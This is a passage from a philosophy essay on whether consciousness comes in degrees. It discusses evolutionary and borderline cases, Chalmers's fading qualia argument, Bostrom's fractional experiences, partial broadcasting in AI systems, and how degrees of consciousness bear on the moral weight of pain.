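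2. Nervous systems probably first evolved to coordinate the movements of a many-celled body. *Hydra*, a small relative of the jellyfish, has four separate nerve nets with different jobs.
3. In the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, animals began to hunt one another. Their nervous systems had to separate the effects of their own movements from events around them, as those of nematode worms with about 300 neurons do today.
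4. Patterns of activity across the whole brain came to guide action while responding to several senses at once, so an animal could react to its situation as a whole.

Godfrey-Smith offers this as an account of how experience could have arisen, and admits that some of his guesses may be wrong. He also uses it to answer Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, who compare having a point of view to being a member of the United Nations, which a country either is or isn't. He replies that a point of view can become more or less definite, and thinks life is a better comparison. Viruses have some of the capacities that make up life and lack others, and he thinks it is better not to talk as if being alive were one definite property.

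If simple animals resemble viruses in this way, their experience is partial without being faint. A virus has part of what living things have, rather than a dim form of life. Godfrey-Smith therefore rejects giving each organism a sentience score, such as 0.6 or 0.2, or even ranking all organisms. Here he disagrees with integrated information theory, which holds that very simple systems can have a tiny amount of exactly what we have.

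Content also changes throughout this history. New senses let animals perceive new things, and Godfrey-Smith suggests that some animals may experience a good deal at once without separating it into colours, shapes and so on. That would be a difference in specificity. Someone who thinks our two readers are equally conscious could therefore accept his whole account.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that human experience is both broad and focused, and he provisionally assumes that breadth came first and our ancestors acquired focus later. If so, there were once experiences without a centre, which counts against Watzl's claim that consciousness is essentially divided into centre and periphery. But Godfrey-Smith allows that focus might have come first, because even some complex animals seem to have rather disunified minds.

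### Borderline experience

A gradual history also suggests that some animals are borderline cases of consciousness. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel argues for such cases by ruling out the alternatives. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, gives a short version of the argument from evolution:

1. Evolution led from the first single-celled organisms to human beings by a very long series of small changes.
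2. It is incredible that one of these changes took living things from no experience at all to definite experience.
3. If none of them did, and there are no borderline cases, then either everything is conscious or nothing is.
4. Both of these views are extreme, so we should accept borderline cases.

The second step is not quite certain. Godfrey-Smith grants that biology might contain an abrupt change, as when water freezes, and experience could then have begun abruptly too. But without a reason to believe in such a change, the argument is strong.

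The main objection to borderline cases of consciousness is that we can't imagine one. When we try, we imagine some experience, and then the case isn't borderline. Schwitzgebel replies in *An Argument for the Existence of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) that the demand to imagine one is unfair, because it asks us to imagine how a state definitely feels when a borderline state doesn't definitely feel like anything.

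A borderline experience needn't be a weak one. If something brushes against a jellyfish's tentacle, there could be no fact about whether the strength of the jellyfish's experience is 0 or 8, and that wouldn't mean the strength is 4.

### Replacing neurons with chips

Animals differ from us in what they perceive and do, so it is hard to tell a lower degree of consciousness from poorer content. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a case in which behaviour and judgement stay exactly the same. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) He wants to show that any system organised like a conscious brain, down to fine detail, has the same experiences, even if it consists of silicon chips. The argument assumes the opposite and derives something hard to believe:

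1. Suppose that a robot's chips affect one another exactly as a certain person's neurons do, but the robot has no experience.
2. Surgeons could replace the person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same jobs, until he was just like the robot.
3. Someone halfway through this process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would say and judge exactly what the original person would.
4. At some point in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
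5. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron could destroy a rich field of experience, and the laws of nature would contain a kind of jump that we find nowhere else.
6. If it faded, Joe would be wrong about nearly all of his experiences, although he was rational and paying attention.
7. Neither is plausible, so experience probably stays the same throughout, and the robot is conscious after all.

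Chalmers doesn't claim this is a proof, since people can be wrong about what they experience. Some blind people, for instance, insist that they can see. But their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

The fading in the sixth step is mostly a change in content. Chalmers imagines Joe at a basketball game, where Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but may be seeing tepid pink and murky brown. Joe complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble. Shades that look different to the original person look the same to Joe. But pink is a different colour from red, and someone who sees pink isn't for that reason less conscious of it. Chalmers also mentions the faintest of red experiences, which could mean that the red is as bright as ever but Joe is barely conscious of it.

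He argues that some detail must go too. If Joe kept every distinction between shades until the end, they would all vanish together, which would be another sudden disappearance. But his conclusion doesn't follow if strength fades first. In the first section's illustration, four contents had a total weight of 10. If we halve every weight ten times, all four contents remain, but their total weight is only about 0.01. When they vanish, the number of contents drops from four to none, while the amount of experience hardly changes.

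If Joe's experiences lose only their strength, he makes far fewer mistakes. He is right that the uniforms look bright red and right about which shades look different. His only mistake is thinking they strike him strongly. Mogensen points out that when we try to attend to our experience of the sky, we usually end up attending to its blue color. If we learn about experiences mainly through what they present, Joe could understandably miss a difference that wasn't in their content.

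This reply is convincing for colours but less so for pain. If Joe says he has a throbbing headache but barely feels it, he has overlooked what is usually the most obvious thing about a headache. Chalmers's argument is therefore weaker, though not worthless, if fading means losing strength rather than losing content.

If the argument succeeds, it rules out a difference in degree of consciousness between two people whose brains work in exactly the same way. A relational theorist could then no longer say that one of our two readers is more strongly acquainted with the R although nothing in her brain works differently. But the readers could still differ in degree if their brains work differently. Chalmers accepts that experience can fade as someone falls asleep, because the brain's functioning changes too, and a drowsy person doesn't normally believe that he is having intense experiences.

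### Falling off a cliff

One way to resist the argument is to accept that experience could disappear suddenly. Mogensen discusses a model by Sebastián and Martínez (2024) in which the vividness of an experience, *H*, changes at the rate

*LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

Here *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. Vividness settles where this rate is zero. Apart from *H* = 0, the stable level is given by

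*H*² = (1 + √(1 + 4*L*))/2,

which has a solution only if *L* is at least −0.25.

| *L* | Level at which vividness settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.25 | 0.71 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

As *L* falls, vividness decreases slowly to 0.71, and then the next tiny reduction in *L* makes it collapse. Mogensen objects that we have no reason to think vividness follows this equation. He adds that even in the model, vividness passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 as it collapses, so it still fades rather than jumps. Both objections seem right to me, but the model shows that a small change in the brain could have a large effect on the strength of experience.

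### When there is no fact about Joe

Mogensen's answer is that Joe's experience neither fades nor vanishes at a definite point. Suppose that being conscious is having a certain overall pattern of activity *in a brain*. The pattern stays the same during the replacement, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage there is no fact about whether they have a bronze of Aristotle, but they definitely don't have a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a dimmer one.

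Some theories of vagueness allow a claim to be true to a degree, but "Joe is conscious" can be partly true without Joe having a weaker experience. Suppose that Joe is conscious if and only if he has a brain, and that there are five acceptable definitions of "brain", which require at least 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% of the parts to be neurons. If 55% of Joe's parts are neurons, he has a brain on three of the five definitions, and we could say that "Joe is conscious" is true to degree 0.6. But he has the whole vivid experience on those three definitions and none on the other two, so there is no definition on which he has an experience with 60% of the usual strength.

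This is a good reply to the dilemma between fading and sudden loss, but it depends on a strong assumption. If surgeons began by replacing only the neurons that deal with sight, we might expect Joe to go blind while still hearing the crowd, and to insist wrongly that he could see. Mogensen has to deny this. He assumes that the parts of a brain produce experience only by belonging to a larger pattern, so Joe can't lose sight alone. Anyone who thinks the visual areas can produce visual experience by themselves will reject this assumption.

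### A fraction of an experience

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes another way for Joe's experience to fade. He first argues that making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain creates a second pain, since otherwise there would be nothing wrong with making the copy. If the universe is infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere already, so if exact copies shared a single pain, nobody could ever cause a new one.

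He then considers how one experience becomes two. Suppose a computer runs a program that produces experience, and we split the computer lengthways by sliding insulation down the middle of every wire and component. By the end, two separate computers are running the same program. If we completely insulate one part before starting the next, at some point the insulated portion is large enough to produce a second copy of *some* of the experience. The copy might include the sight of the R but not the hum of the lamp, and whatever it included would be there in full.

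We could instead put thin insulation everywhere between the computer's two halves and gradually thicken it. While the insulation is thin, signals could cross at any moment, though by luck none might cross during a particular run. Bostrom argues that whether the halves count as two computers depends on how reliably they stay apart, which is a matter of degree. The insulation affects every part of the experience equally, so we can't say that one part exists twice and another only once. On his view, there could be 1.78 experiences, all exactly alike.

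A single computer with unreliable parts could likewise produce less than one experience. If each step of a program has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that 1,000 steps all go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If they all do, the computer passes through the same states as a reliable one. Bostrom thinks any cut-off for how reliable the parts must be would be arbitrary, so he concludes that a lucky run might produce, say, 0.85 of an experience.

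He is describing the amount of experience rather than its vividness. He considers calling this quantity "intensity" but warns that the term is misleading, because a pain that falls from 1 unit to 0.3 feels exactly the same. There is less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people do. Two readers with identical experiences of the R have twice as much experience between them as one reader, but neither is more conscious of the letter than she would be alone. The quantity also fails Lee's difference criterion, since it can change without changing what the experience is like.

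If Joe's experience fades in this way, he doesn't overlook anything, because the experience he has left feels the same as before. Mogensen objects that either the quantity never reaches zero, so the robot at the end of the series is conscious, or it does reach zero and a vivid experience disappears all at once. Bostrom could reply that only a tiny fraction of an experience disappears at the last step.

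A thousandth of a headache is harder to understand. Bostrom allows that we might instead say there is no fact about how many experiences these cases involve. Using fractions would then make our idea of a mind more precise.

### Partial broadcasting in AI systems

An AI system with perfectly reliable parts could also be a partial case. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel points out that an AI system can make information available to only some of its other processes. He infers that the start of a broadcast can also be partial, and that some systems might be neither definitely conscious nor definitely nonconscious.

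Suppose two programs represent the same R in the same detail, but one passes it to three of ten other processes and the other to all ten. On the version of workspace theory that requires *enough* availability for consciousness, three processes may be a borderline case. On the version that equates consciousness with availability, the first program is definitely conscious of the R, but to a lower degree than the second. Schwitzgebel's point about design doesn't show which version is right.

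Engineers could match the content of two programs much more exactly than an experimenter could match two readers, because they could copy the representation of the R from one program to the other. But we could learn about degrees of consciousness from the programs only if we already knew that both had experiences.

### How much a pain matters

If consciousness comes in degrees, those degrees might affect how much weight we should give to suffering. The Global Priorities Institute, in its *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, asks whether two equally intense pains could differ in how conscious they are. If so, we might think the less conscious pain was less bad.

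Most people seem to connect consciousness with moral worth. *Dimensions of Moral Status* reports two online studies that used the five dimensions from Birch and colleagues. Participants tended to give higher ratings for moral worth to beings they rated as more conscious, and signs of rich visual processing affected both ratings more than signs of self-awareness did. But how well an animal sees doesn't tell us how much pain it feels, so the fact that a sheep may see less detail than we do is no reason to discount the pain of its broken leg.

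Even with a better measure of consciousness, we could easily count the same difference twice. Suppose we can measure how strong pains feel, and that a pain twice as strong is twice as bad. A woman has a pain of 8, and three sheep each have a pain of 4. There is enough painkiller for either the woman or all three sheep. We decide that the sheep are only half as conscious of their pains as the woman is of hers, because their pains feel half as strong.

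| How we measure badness | The woman | Each sheep | All three sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt strength | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Felt strength × degree of consciousness | 8 × 1 = 8 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 6 |

If we go by felt strength, we should treat the sheep, but if we multiply strength by degree of consciousness, we should treat the woman. However, the sheep got a degree of 0.5 only because their pains felt weaker, and their strength of 4 already reflects that. Multiplying makes each sheep's pain a quarter as bad as the woman's when it should be half as bad.

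If Morales is right that the strength of an experience is its degree of consciousness, multiplying the two is always a mistake. Multiplying them would make sense only if two pains could feel equally strong but differ in how conscious they were, and it is hard to say what this could mean. If the less conscious pain hurts less, its felt strength should already be lower. If it hurts just as much, it isn't clear why it should matter less.

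Multiplying would make sense if the first number measured something else. A vet might estimate a sheep's pain at 8 from the size of the injury, then multiply by 0.5 because she thinks sheep feel such injuries half as strongly as people do. The result, 4, reflects the difference only once. Multiplying by Bostrom's quantity would also make sense, since 0.3 of a pain of 8 is less pain in the same way that one such pain is less than two. And if the vet thought there was only a 50% chance that sheep feel pain at all, she could multiply by 0.5 to get the expected badness.

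Borderline pains are more difficult. If there is no fact about whether a jellyfish has a pain of 8 or no pain, more research won't settle the question, so we can't treat it as an ordinary risk. The jellyfish doesn't have a pain of 4 either. We might still decide to give its borderline pain half the weight of a definite pain of 8, but we would need a moral reason for that fraction, and we couldn't get one by measuring how strongly the jellyfish feels.
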